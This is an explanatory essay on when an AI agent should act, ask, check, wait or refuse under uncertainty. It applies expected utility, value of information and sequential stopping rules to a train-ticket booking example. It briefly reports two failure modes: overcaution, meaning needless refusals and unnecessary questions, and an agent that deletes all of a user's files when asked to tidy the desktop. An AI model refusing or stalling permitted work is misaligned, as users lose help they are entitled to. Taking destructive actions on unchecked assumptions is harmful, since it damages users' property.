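# When an Uncertain Assistant Should Act Rather Than Keep Gathering Information

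## The choice between acting, asking, waiting and refusing

An AI assistant is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out requests made in ordinary language. Many assistants work as agents, which means they can use tools to do things like search a timetable, send an email, change a file or pay with the user's card. People seldom spell out everything they want, so an agent must often decide whether it knows enough to go ahead. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain, has an account of when to stop learning and act, and researchers have begun to apply it to these systems.

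A traveller asks an assistant for a ticket on the early train to Edinburgh next Thursday. The operator sells two fares. The cheap one allows no changes or refunds. The flexible one costs more, but the traveller can move it to another train or return it for a refund minus a fee. The traveller has not said which to buy. The request is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out something the assistant needs in order to know which action is right. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the similar case of a request for a flight to London that doesn't mention budget, departure time or layovers, and points out that a more capable model would not solve the problem. Only the traveller can supply the missing detail, and they may not have thought about it yet.

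### Five options and their prices

The assistant can simply buy the fare that looks right. This gets the traveller a ticket without delay, but if the guess is wrong, they have paid for flexibility they did not want or hold a ticket that becomes worthless when the meeting moves. The assistant can also learn from acting, because a traveller who replies to the confirmation that the other fare would have been better has told it as much as an answer to a question would have. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its model. The paper separates terminal actions, which end the interaction, from actions that the user can correct, and finds that when corrections are easy to make, asking first is often no better than acting and then being corrected. If the assistant has bought the non-refundable fare,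 the correction comes too late for this trip and helps only with the next one.

Asking the traveller directly can supply the missing preference. But it interrupts them, and it also delays the task if they are in a meeting and don't reply until the evening.

The assistant can also check facts itself. The operator's website gives the exact terms of both fares, the calendar shows whether Thursday's meeting is firm, and old receipts show what the traveller bought before. Checking takes some time and computing, and may involve looking through mail the traveller did not expect the assistant to open, but it does not interrupt anyone.

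Waiting is risky too, because the fare may rise or the train may sell out. While it waits, the assistant can learn only what others volunteer, for example if the organiser confirms the meeting or the traveller adds to the request. Sometimes an assistant waits only to choose a better moment. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to set up appointments. Horvitz found that people spent more time on longer messages before opening the calendar, and made LookOut wait longer before making its offer on those messages.

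The assistant can also refuse. The traveller then either books the ticket alone or forgets to. Refusing prevents the assistant from buying the wrong fare, but it learns nothing about which fare was right.

### Belief, utility and reversibility

Comparing these options takes two kinds of number. One is a probability, or degree of belief, which is how confident the assistant should be that the traveller wants the flexible fare, given what it has seen so far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the two main elements of this approach. Degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability and change with new evidence according to a fixed rule.

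Under Bayes' rule, the assistant multiplies its old degree of belief in each hypothesis about what the traveller wants by the probability of the new evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the last six receipts are all for flexible fares. A traveller who values flexibility is much more likely to have those receipts than a bargain hunter is, so the assistant becomes more confident that the traveller wants a flexible fare. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues apply the same rule to everything the user writes, including the first request, answers and corrections.

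The other number is utility, which measures how good an outcome is for the person, or how strongly the person prefers it. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o)

Here P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o if one does A, and U(o) is its utility. Under expected utility theory, one should choose the act with the highest sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so one should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order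 of preference is the same, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so one should leave it.

An assistant may know that a traveller likes low prices and dislikes losing money on unused tickets, and still not know which fare to buy, because the choice depends on how strong each preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains how one could in principle measure this by offering gambles. If someone ranks Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam last, and is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a three-in-four chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up their scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. An assistant won't put a customer through this to buy a train ticket, so it has to estimate the strength of preferences from less evidence.

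Expected utility is the prevailing theory of rational choice, but it is contested. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the theory's rivals, lists four challenges: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, probabilities too vague for a single number, and aversion to risk. The last two can matter even when the decision is about a railway ticket. An assistant with a new customer may have no good basis for any particular probability, and some people would pay more to avoid the worry than the theory's average would justify.

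LookOut applies the theory to three of the five options. The program estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something from the text of an email. Horvitz assigned a utility to each of four outcomes, acting or not acting when the user did or did not want the service, and added two more for asking. Asking is usually less annoying than an unwanted action and less convenient than a wanted one. These utilities produce two thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one. The thresholds change with the circumstances. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in other work, so the program needs more confidence before it acts. It can act with less confidence when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help then does more harm.

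Whether an action can be undone matters especially in these calculations. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into three classes. Some leave the outside world unchanged, like reading a timetable. Some are reversible, because a second action can exactly cancel them. The rest are irreversible, because making up for them is impossible or would take too many resources.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, prefer a five-level scale because many actions can be only partly undone. They set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. Much of what people call undoing is only compensation, such as the refund on a flexible ticket, less the fee. An email telling the client when the traveller will arrive is a disclosure,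 which nobody can take back, even by deleting the message.

The higher fare buys the ability to change or cancel the ticket. An assistant that wrongly picks the flexible fare wastes at most the difference in price, while one that wrongly picks the cheap fare may waste the whole ticket. That does not make the flexible fare the right default, since most meetings take place as scheduled and the extra money is then wasted. But an assistant that considers only which fare is more probably wanted will miss the difference in size between the two mistakes.

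### What only the person can settle

The traveller has said nothing about the fare, which leaves the assistant uncertain about two things. The first is whether the meeting will move. This is factual uncertainty, and checking the calendar or asking the organiser can reduce it, possibly more than asking the traveller would. The second is how much the traveller minds paying extra to stay free to change plans. This is value uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what the person wants or what would be good for them. Receipts are evidence about it, sometimes strong evidence, but the traveller has the final say.

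*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when an agent confuses what it should ask the user with what it can look up. In the paper's example, an airline customer wants to move to a later flight. An agent that only asks questions learns what the customer means by "later", but then asks for a ticket number it could have retrieved itself. An agent that only looks things up finds the reservation and the available flights, but books the wrong one because it never learns what "later" means. The agent that succeeds first asks about the customer's preference, then looks up the rest.

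To tell the two kinds apart, they have a model write down several plausible readings of what the user wants and predict the next action under each. If different readings lead to different actions, the agent should ask the user. If the next action is unclear even within a single reading, the agent is missing information about the world and should check. The agent should ask before checking, because the user's answer may determine which facts are worth checking.

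The assistant also doesn't need to ask about every open detail. A prompt in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a workable test, which is whether a real user would be satisfied with any valid option or probably has something specific in mind that they failed to mention. Most people would accept any carriage number but probably have a particular fare in mind. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) adds an instruction to ask only about the user's intent and never about data that tools can retrieve.

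Li and colleagues examined 19,022 uncertain steps from τ-bench, a test in which agents handle simulated customer requests for a shop and an airline. In 89.1% of them the missing information lay in records, rules or calculations, and in 10.9% it lay with the user. That ratio won't necessarily hold for other work, because customer service runs on databases and the largest category of uncertain steps involved finding the right customer, order or reservation. An assistant helping someone write a wedding speech can look up far less and needs to ask the user far more.

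### Two errors, one of them hard to see

An assistant can err by acting when it should have asked, or by holding back when it should have acted. Holding back includes asking or searching unnecessarily, waiting to book while the fare rises, and refusing a reasonable request.

Developers worry both about assistants that act on wrong assumptions and about assistants that are too cautious. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who wants a tidier computer desktop and an assistant that deletes all the files. Under its guidance, the assistant should work out which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and ask where appropriate. But OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also expects agents to fill in missing details on their own while keeping side effects under control, so asking about every gap would be a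 failure too. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the corresponding document for the Claude models, states more bluntly that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe and that the risk of too much caution is "just as real" as the risk of harm.

The second error, asking a needless question, is nonetheless much easier to overlook. A traveller who ends up with the wrong fare has a useless ticket and a reason to complain, but one who answers a needless question loses only half a minute, still gets the right fare and is unlikely to complain. To show that the question was needless, someone would have to know what the assistant would have done without the answer, and ordinary records do not contain that. Li and colleagues did find 645 needless questions among their 19,022 steps, but only by having a language model label every step with the correct actions and tool results in view, and then checking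 the labels by hand. Few companies examine their own logs that way. The method also catches only questions that a lookup could have answered, so it would miss a question about a preference that made no difference to the booking.

In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that when an agent acts on a guess, it usually does so silently, leaving no record of what it did not know and giving no one a chance to step in. They add that researchers have built tests for models that refuse too much but have no systematic way to catch agents that proceed on too little information. Common product measures, such as the share of tasks completed and the number of turns taken, even penalize agents for asking, whether or not they had good reason to.

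Lucky guesses and needless questions both go unnoticed. But a bad guess eventually leaves someone with a loss they can document, which a needless question never does, however many people it interrupts. Product measures count questions but don't separate the needless ones from those that prevented a mistake, so a developer who relies on them will discourage both kinds.

### Why refusal is a different matter

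Refusing ends the task, so it doesn't belong with asking and checking as another form of caution. Asking, checking and waiting all leave the task open, and each can bring in evidence that changes what the assistant does next. If the assistant tells the traveller that it cannot help with tickets, it learns nothing about the fare, and learning the fare would no longer change what it does.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian distinguish pausing from refusing a task. In the pause they recommend, the agent holds off on only the next step, states what is missing, and then asks the user a question, runs a single bounded check, or hands over to a human. *AgentAbstain* (2026) likewise treats when to ask as a separate problem from when to refuse, and pairs situations where an agent should hold back with near-identical ones where it should act.

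Researchers have for years measured over-refusal, the refusal of requests that were appropriate to fulfil. Those counts are at best indirect evidence of excessive watchfulness, the habit of gathering more information than is worthwhile. The standard tests use safe prompts that share surface features with dangerous ones, so they create doubt about whether to help at all, whereas the traveller's assistant knows that it should buy a ticket and is unsure only which one. A model could refuse a harmless chemistry question and still buy a non-refundable fare without checking first. A general lean towards caution in training may produce both needless refusals and needless questions, but only a test that counts the questions could establish that.

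## What a question is worth

A question to the traveller is needless if the answer would not improve the booking enough to justify the interruption. To judge that, an assistant has to predict what it would do after each possible answer and how much the traveller would benefit. Decision theorists developed this calculation for people deciding whether to pay for an experiment before making a choice. Raiffa and Schlaifer set it out in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard developed it further in papers from 1966 onwards.

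Value of information is the expected gain in the quality of a decision from learning something before deciding, before subtracting the cost of learning it. For a question Q with possible answers y, and a choice among acts a, the formula is

VoI(Q) = Σ_y P(y) · max_a EU(a | y) − max_a EU(a)

The last term is the expected utility of the best act given the assistant's current beliefs. To get the sum, the assistant updates its beliefs on each possible answer, finds the expected utility of the best act given those new beliefs, weights it by the probability of that answer, and adds the results. If every answer would settle the matter, the formula gives the expected value of perfect information, and no other question about the same matter can be worth more. Answers are often partial or mistaken, and then the formula gives the expected value of imperfect information.

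Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (1991), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, apply this to programs that help doctors choose diagnostic tests. A test's net value is its value of information minus its cost, and the program recommends a test only if its net value is above zero. A test has no value of information if the doctor would do the same thing whatever the result.

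### The ticket in numbers

Suppose the right fare has a utility of 10 to the traveller and the wrong one 0, and the assistant is 80% sure from old receipts that the flexible fare is right. Buying it now has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8. With a perfect answer, the assistant would always buy the right fare and the expected utility would be 10, so the answer is worth 2. If the interruption lowers the traveller's utility by 1, the assistant should ask.

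Travellers sometimes reply in a hurry or misread the question. Suppose the reply is correct nine times in ten, whichever fare they want. With probability 0.74 the reply will be "flexible", and the assistant will be 97% sure that the traveller wants the flexible fare. With probability 0.26 it will be "cheap", and the assistant will be 69% sure that the traveller wants the cheap one, which is enough to change the purchase. The assistant buys the right fare 90% of the time, for an expected utility of 9. The reply raises expected utility by 1 and asking lowers it by 1, so asking is exactly as good as buying without asking.

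If replies were correct only 75% of the time, the question would be worth nothing, because the assistant would buy the flexible fare even after hearing "cheap". It would still think the flexible fare more likely, at 57%.

| Situation | Best act without asking | After the answer | Value of the answer | Value minus a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief 0.8, wrong fare worth 0, perfect answer | 8 | 10 | 2 | +1 |
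| The same, but the answer is right 90% of the time | 8 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Belief 0.95, perfect answer | 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Belief 0.8, the operator exchanges a wrong fare and the traveller keeps 8 | 9.6 | 10 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Belief 0.8, a wrong fare costs 50, buying nothing yields 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | +9 |

In the last row, buying the flexible fare now has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2. Without an answer, the assistant does best to buy nothing, so the question is worth the whole value of the trip.

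The assistant is equally confident in four of the five rows, yet it should ask in two of them, can do either in one and should not ask in the other. When a wrong fare is worth 0, a perfect answer is no longer worth asking for once the assistant is more than 90% sure. When a wrong fare costs 50, the cut-off is above 98%. When the fare is exchangeable, asking is never worthwhile, because even an assistant that has no idea which fare is right can gain only 1 from the answer. These differences are a good reason to distrust any rule of the form "ask when confidence is below 90%". Dong and colleagues complain that developers have to retune such thresholds for each task.

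The table puts the burden of asking and the benefit of the answer on one scale, but the choice of scale can change which question looks more valuable. Raiffa and Schlaifer measured information by how much it raises expected utility, while Howard measured it by the most the decision maker should pay for it. According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, the two measures are guaranteed to rank sources of information the same way across different decisions only if utility is linear, meaning the decision maker is indifferent to risk. In one of its examples, two departments of a company are equally averse to risk, and each could learn how its own gamble will turn out. Over a range of risk tolerances, the information raises expected utility more in the first department, but the second should pay more for it. The measures could also disagree for an assistant that can interrupt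 a cautious person only a few times a day and has to choose which errand to ask about.

### Why free information cannot hurt an ideal reasoner

None of the answers in the table has a negative value. This holds in general, under conditions that the next part covers. Philosophers usually credit the result to a short 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good, though Frank Ramsey sketched a version in the 1920s, as Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* (1990). Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, draws attention to a neglected forerunner from 1931.

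An act's expected utility now equals the average of its expected utilities after each possible answer, weighted by the probabilities of the answers. With the 90% reliable reply, for example, buying the flexible fare would be worth about 9.73 after "flexible" and 3.08 after "cheap", and 0.74 × 9.73 + 0.26 × 3.08 comes to 8, the value it has now. After any answer, the assistant can still choose the act it would have chosen without asking, or a better one if there is one. Deciding after the answer therefore has at least as high an expected utility as deciding now.

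It is strictly larger if some possible answer would make the original choice no longer the best one. Here that answer is "cheap", which has a 26% chance.

The guarantee holds only on average. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, shows how a true piece of evidence can leave someone worse off. A person thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying in has a utility of 8 in any weather, while going out has a utility of 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out averages 7, so they plan to stay in. Then they learn, correctly, that it is not raining. Going out now has an expected utility of 10, so they go out, but it is windy and they get 6 instead of 8. Finding out whether it was raining was still the right decision, because before they knew the result, it raised their expected utility from 8 to about 9.3.

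### Where the proof fails

Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls it clearly false that gathering free information never hurts. That holds only if the information also leaves the available acts and their outcomes unchanged. Schwarz gives the example of a reader who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and could first find out who the villain is. Knowing would spoil the novel, so the reader is better off choosing uninformed. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up. An assistant can easily make the same mistake. If it is planning a surprise birthday trip, asking the guest of honour which weekend suits could spoil the surprise.

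The reasoner must also expect to respond well to what it learns. Skyrms imagines a prisoner about to receive a brain parasite that will make them believe the opposite of any experimental result, and a compulsive loser who learns correctly and then picks the worst act available. Neither should want more evidence. A more common failure is to take every reply at face value. If the traveller's replies are correct 75% of the time and the assistant always buys the fare they indicate, its expected payoff is 7.5. Without asking, it would have been 8, so asking leaves the assistant worse off even though there is no penalty for asking.

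Good's proof also assumes that the possible answers are true and that they divide up the possibilities without overlap. Pettigrew gives a case where truth alone is not enough. A handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre, and someone is offered a bet that pays 3 if it is teal and loses 2 otherwise. The bet has an expected value of −1/3, so they should decline it. Suppose they can first ask the owner about the colour, and the owner will reply "rose or teal" if it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. Both replies are true. But a listener who only rules out the colour the reply leaves out will think teal 50% likely after either one, and so will always accept a bet that they were right to decline.

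The fix is to update on having received that particular reply. The owner says "teal or ochre" only when the handkerchief is ochre, so a listener who knows this would decline after hearing it, and the question would be worth 1/3. Philosophers disagree about whether a reasoner can always do this, since it requires knowing which circumstances would produce each reply. People who answer an assistant's questions are often vague in this way, so the assistant has to model why they gave the answer they did.

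Free information can be unwelcome to people whose preferences do not fit expected utility theory. Pettigrew uses an example from the economist Maurice Allais, in which people choose between two options in a lottery with 100 tickets. The first option pays £1 million on every ticket. The second pays £1 million on tickets 1 to 89, nothing on ticket 90 and £5 million on tickets 91 to 100. Allais claimed that many people take the certain million, but that many of them switch to the second option if tickets 1 to 89 pay nothing under either option.

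Suppose they can find out, before choosing, whether their ticket is among the first 89. If it isn't, the two choices become identical, so they must choose the same way in both. They would therefore have to give up the option they now prefer in one of the two choices, and for that choice they would rather not know about the ticket. Such people are not obviously irrational. An assistant acting for one of them could not assume that they would want all free information.

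The other counterexamples involve predictors. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if she expected the chooser to take only that box, and nothing if she expected them to also take a second, open box containing $1,000. Evidential decision theory, which ranks an act by how good it would be to learn that one had performed it, recommends taking only the closed box. Skyrms points out that a follower of this theory will refuse a free look inside. After looking, they would take both boxes whatever they saw, and the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the closed box empty. Schwarz constructs a similar case against causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they bring about. In his case, the predictor fills the boxes according to whether she expects the chooser to check for rain, and checking lowers the expected prize from $1 to 50 cents. These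 predictor cases don't matter for buying train tickets, but the surprise party, the gullible assistant and the vague reply do, and an assistant's designer can do something about all three.

### Removing uncertainty without improving the decision

Many systems instead choose their questions by expected information gain, which is the expected fall in uncertainty from an observation, whether or not it would change any decision. Researchers usually measure the uncertainty as entropy, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. *CLAIM* (2026) describes one such system, which collects answers to a user's query from several language models, groups them by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. It repeats this after adding each candidate question and a simulated reply, then selects the question that lowers the entropy most.

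When the assistant is 80% sure about the fare, its uncertainty is 0.72 bits, and a perfect answer removes all of it. The information gain is therefore 0.72 bits whether a wrong fare is worthless, can be exchanged or costs 50, but the answer is worth 2, 0.4 and 10 in those three cases respectively.

An assistant that tries to reduce its total uncertainty can also favour a question that has no value. Suppose it does not know which of eight equally likely clients the traveller will meet, and the client has no bearing on the fare. Asking about the client would remove three bits of uncertainty, about four times as much as asking about the fare. The assistant would therefore ask about the client first, even though the answer would not change the purchase.

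Information gain can differ from a question's worth even if the assistant counts only its uncertainty about the fare. This restriction excludes uncertainty about the client, but the reply about the fare that is correct 75% of the time still removes 0.12 bits on average, and the assistant buys the flexible ticket whatever the reply is.

Information gain can be calculated without estimating utilities, which are hard to get right. It is a reasonable substitute for value of information when the task is just to identify something and all mistakes are equally bad. The two measures are equal when the "act" is to state probabilities and the utility is the logarithm of the probability given to the truth. Booking, buying and deleting fit neither case. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that choosing questions by value of information led to more success with fewer questions than choosing them by information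 gain.

### Answers that help only together

Applying the formula to one question at a time means assuming that the assistant will act as soon as it has the answer. Decision theorists call this a myopic calculation, or one-step lookahead. It can badly undervalue two questions whose answers are useful only in combination.

Suppose two colleagues are going to Edinburgh, each independently and equally likely to travel on Wednesday or Thursday. A joint ticket is right if they travel on the same day, and separate tickets are right if they don't. The right purchase is worth 10 and the wrong one 0, so buying without asking has an expected value of 5. Asking only one colleague, whichever it is, is worth nothing because the chance of a shared day stays at 50%. Asking both reveals the right purchase and raises the expected value to 10, so the two answers together are worth 5. If each question reduces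 the payoff by 1, asking both has a net value of 3. But an assistant that looks only one question ahead gives each question a net value of −1, asks neither, and guesses which ticket to buy. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) uses the abstract form of this example. Choosing questions by one-step information gain fails here too, because neither answer alone reduces the uncertainty about the purchase.

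The problem can also arise when each clue is informative on its own. In the example of the single traveller, suppose that an old email and a calendar entry each indicate the right fare 75% of the time, independently. Neither is worth checking alone, because one hint of "cheap" would not overturn an 80% belief in the flexible fare. Two such hints would lower that belief to 31% and change the purchase, so checking both is worth about 0.6. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, prove that value of information lacks a property called submodularity, under which each new observation adds less than it would have added earlier. They explain that it may take several observations to convince someone to change their action. For measures that have this property, always picking the best next observation guarantees at least about 63% of the best possible result,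 but that guarantee does not extend to value of information.

Considering every possible sequence of questions would solve this, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of questions. Heckerman and colleagues propose a compromise for cases where no single test is worth its cost. Their procedure ranks the tests by net value, then evaluates the first two together, the first three, and so on. If any of these groups is worth its total cost, the doctor carries out the first test and the program recalculates. This procedure would identify the email and the calendar entry as a pair worth checking. In its basic form, it would miss the pair of colleagues, because it assumes that the clues are independent once the truth is known. If two people are travelling on the same day, one person's answer determines the other's.

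It is less clear how often looking only one question ahead does harm. Heckerman and colleagues cite an early study of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease, in which looking only one test ahead did not significantly reduce accuracy. They add that researchers had hardly investigated the matter. Recent methods for language models, including those of Dong and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, also look one question ahead. An assistant can easily reduce the problem by treating "ask both colleagues in one message" as a single candidate question, with its own value and drawbacks.

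### How people decide whether to ask

People are unlikely to do these sums in their heads, but their behaviour might still follow the same pattern. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people ask more when they are uncertain, and whether uncertainty increases asking more when acting without an answer would have worse consequences.

In the first experiment, 125 native English speakers read short scenes, such as a customer walking into a bar and asking what drinks there are. The menu had two categories, for example cocktails and soft drinks, with either two or four drinks in each. The story indicated either that customers were equally likely to want each category or that they almost certainly wanted a particular one. Participants then chose one of four replies: list everything, list only the first category, list only the second, or ask a clarifying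 question. Each person saw all four combinations of menu length and uncertainty.

With the long menu, participants asked more often when they were unsure what the customer wanted. With the short menu, uncertainty made no detectable difference to how often they asked, and they listed everything more often instead. This fits the theory well, because knowing what the customer wants saves little when giving a complete answer takes little effort.

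Tsvilodub and colleagues fitted a model to these choices in which the probability of asking rises with expected regret, which is how far the best available reply is expected to fall short of the reply one would give with full knowledge. Expected regret equals the expected value of perfect information. The model scores a correct short reply as 1, a wrong one as 0, and a reply that lists everything as 1 minus a deduction for the trouble of listing. At the average fitted values, the deduction is 0.32 for the long menu and 0.11 for the short one. With the long menu, an unsure bartender can therefore expect to gain 0.32 from full knowledge, and one who is fairly sure can expect to gain 0.17. With the short menu, both can expect to gain 0.11, because listing everything is the best reply for either of them.

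The model predicted how often people asked, and fit the data clearly better than versions that ignored uncertainty or the burden of giving a complete answer. It predicted the other replies less well, partly because participants tended to pick whichever category the story had mentioned last.

The second experiment looked at how people respond to requests for action. In one scene, a friend in a small kitchen tells the participant to get a pot from the cabinet, and there are one, two or three closed cabinets. In other scenes, a mistake would do more harm, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Tsvilodub and colleagues recruited 120 people and excluded two who failed attention checks. The rest rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to take each action, ask a clarifying question, ask why they should do it, or do nothing.

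A little uncertainty raised the rating for a clarifying question by an estimated 20 points, but more uncertainty didn't raise it further. Tsvilodub and colleagues read this as a threshold, where any real uncertainty prompts people to consider asking. The formula would also produce this pattern if asking seemed to take little effort, since a question worth the effort with two cabinets is worth it with three. Ratings for acting directly fell with each increase in uncertainty, by about 26 points and then 8, though some of this drop may come from people spreading their ratings over more cabinets.

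When mistakes were more serious, people were about 4 points more inclined to ask and about 7 points less inclined to act, both small effects. The jump in asking when uncertainty first appeared was nearly as large when mistakes were minor (19 points) as when they were serious (21). By the arithmetic in the ticket example, the stakes should have mattered much more, since opening the wrong cabinet wastes only a second or two, about as long as it takes to ask. Perhaps people ask a friend such things out of habit or politeness, or perhaps they don't worry much about the damage an imagined sledgehammer would do.

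Neither experiment varied the drawbacks of asking. Tsvilodub and colleagues note that a question takes time, delays the action and can make the asker look incompetent to a superior, and they suggest adding time pressure in future studies.

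## What delay costs and when to stop

In the ticket example so far, the traveller has replied instantly. A real traveller may take a minute or an afternoon to reply, and the fare can rise in the meantime. The cost of delay is the value someone loses by acting later than they could have.

Take the case in which the assistant is 80% sure of the fare, a perfect answer is worth 2 and the interruption costs 1. Suppose the purchase also loses 0.5 in value for every hour that passes before the assistant buys. If the reply takes t hours, asking beats buying immediately by

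2 − 1 − 0.5t

This is above zero only if the reply comes within two hours.

The assistant seldom knows how long a reply will take, but it can decide how long to wait. Suppose the traveller replies at once three times in four and is otherwise in a meeting for six hours. The average wait is an hour and a half, so asking and then waiting as long as it takes gains 0.25. The assistant does better to ask, wait a few minutes, and buy the flexible fare if the traveller hasn't replied. By then it knows the traveller is in the meeting, and waiting for the meeting to end would lose 3 for an answer worth 2. With this time limit, asking gains 0.5.

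Silence doesn't always help an assistant predict when a reply will come, because some people are as likely to reply in the next minute as in any other, however long ago the message arrived. If such a person takes three hours on average, the assistant should not ask, because the expected loss from the delay and the interruption together is 2.5, which is more than the answer is worth. But if it has already asked, it should keep waiting, because the interruption can't be undone and the answer is worth more than the 1.5 it expects to lose by waiting. An assistant therefore needs one calculation for whether to ask and another for when to stop waiting.

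### Wald's two boundaries

A stopping rule determines when to stop collecting evidence and decide. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* traces the best-known one to a complaint by a US Navy captain during the Second World War. To compare two projectile designs, statisticians would fix the number of test firings in advance, perhaps at 1,000, and count the results at the end. The captain objected that an experienced officer might see after a few hundred rounds that one design was obviously better. The economists Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis could not fully solve the problem and took it to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* in 1945.

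Wald's test chooses between two hypotheses. After each observation, the tester works out how many times more probable all the evidence so far would be under the first hypothesis than under the second. If this ratio reaches an upper boundary A, the tester stops and accepts the first hypothesis. If it falls to a lower boundary B, the tester stops and accepts the second. Between the boundaries, the tester makes another observation. The boundaries depend on the error rates one is prepared to tolerate:

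A = (1 − β) / α and B = β / (1 − α)

Here α is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when the second is true, and β is the probability of the opposite mistake. The formulas are approximations, but Wald showed that they work well when both error rates are small.

Suppose an assistant starts with no idea which fare the traveller wants and can look for clues in old emails and receipts. Each clue independently indicates the right fare 75% of the time. A clue for the flexible fare multiplies the ratio by 3, and a clue for the cheap fare divides it by 3. If the assistant tolerates a 10% chance of each mistake, the boundaries are 9 and 1/9, so it stops as soon as one fare is ahead by two clues. This takes 3.2 clues on average and finds the right fare 90% of the time. Always reading five clues and going with the majority would be no more accurate. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that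 no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

Tolerable error rates should depend on the harm each error does. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem* assigns a loss to each mistake and each observation, so the boundaries for stopping become two degrees of belief, one for each hypothesis. In its main example, either mistake carries a loss of 25 and each observation a loss of 1.25. The decision maker should then stop once they are about 79% sure of one hypothesis or 74% sure of the other. Doubling the loss per observation leads to quicker decisions and more mistakes. If that loss is 12.5 or more, observing is never worthwhile, even for someone who has no idea which hypothesis is true.

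The same calculation for the fares, with a wrong fare losing 10 and the assistant starting at 50%, gives these rules:

| Price of one clue | Lead at which to stop | Average number of clues | Chance of the right fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 2.5 | None, buy at once | 0 | 50% |
| 0.68 to 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| 0.27 to 0.68 | 2 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 0.11 to 0.27 | 3 | 5.6 | 96% |

Delay is part of what the assistant gives up for each clue. If each clue takes an hour to find and the purchase loses 0.5 in value every hour, the assistant should stop gathering clues at a lead of two.

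Raising the loss from one mistake moves both boundaries in the same direction. If wrongly buying the cheap fare becomes more harmful, the assistant needs more evidence before it buys that fare and less before it buys the flexible one. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) extended the theory to choices among several actions, where the decision maker can still stop or gather more evidence at every stage.

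In Wald's problem, the boundaries stay the same however many observations the tester has made, because the tester can always make another on the same terms. When an assistant is buying a ticket for Thursday, fewer clues can still arrive in time as departure approaches, so the boundaries should move closer together. At the last moment, the assistant should buy whichever fare is the better bet on the evidence it has.

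### Keeping options open, and losing them

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, found a further reason to wait by studying development that nobody can undo. Suppose building on wild land brings a gain of 2 now. Later it will bring either a further 10 or a loss of 10, with equal probability, depending on how much people come to value the wilderness. A planner who overlooks the chance to learn will compare an average of 2 from building with 0 from leaving the land alone, and build. But a planner who waits to learn which outcome will occur can build only if it is the gain of 10, which is worth 5 on average.

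The chance to learn adds 5 to the value of leaving the land alone. This 5 is the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that quasi-option value differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole. In the example, learning improves the planner's overall prospects by only 3, from 2 to 5, because a planner who could not learn would build and gain 2.

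Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made a similar argument about business investment in a 1994 book. A firm that builds a factory gives up the chance to see how the market develops first, so the expected return has to more than cover the factory's cost. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how their option value relates to the earlier one.

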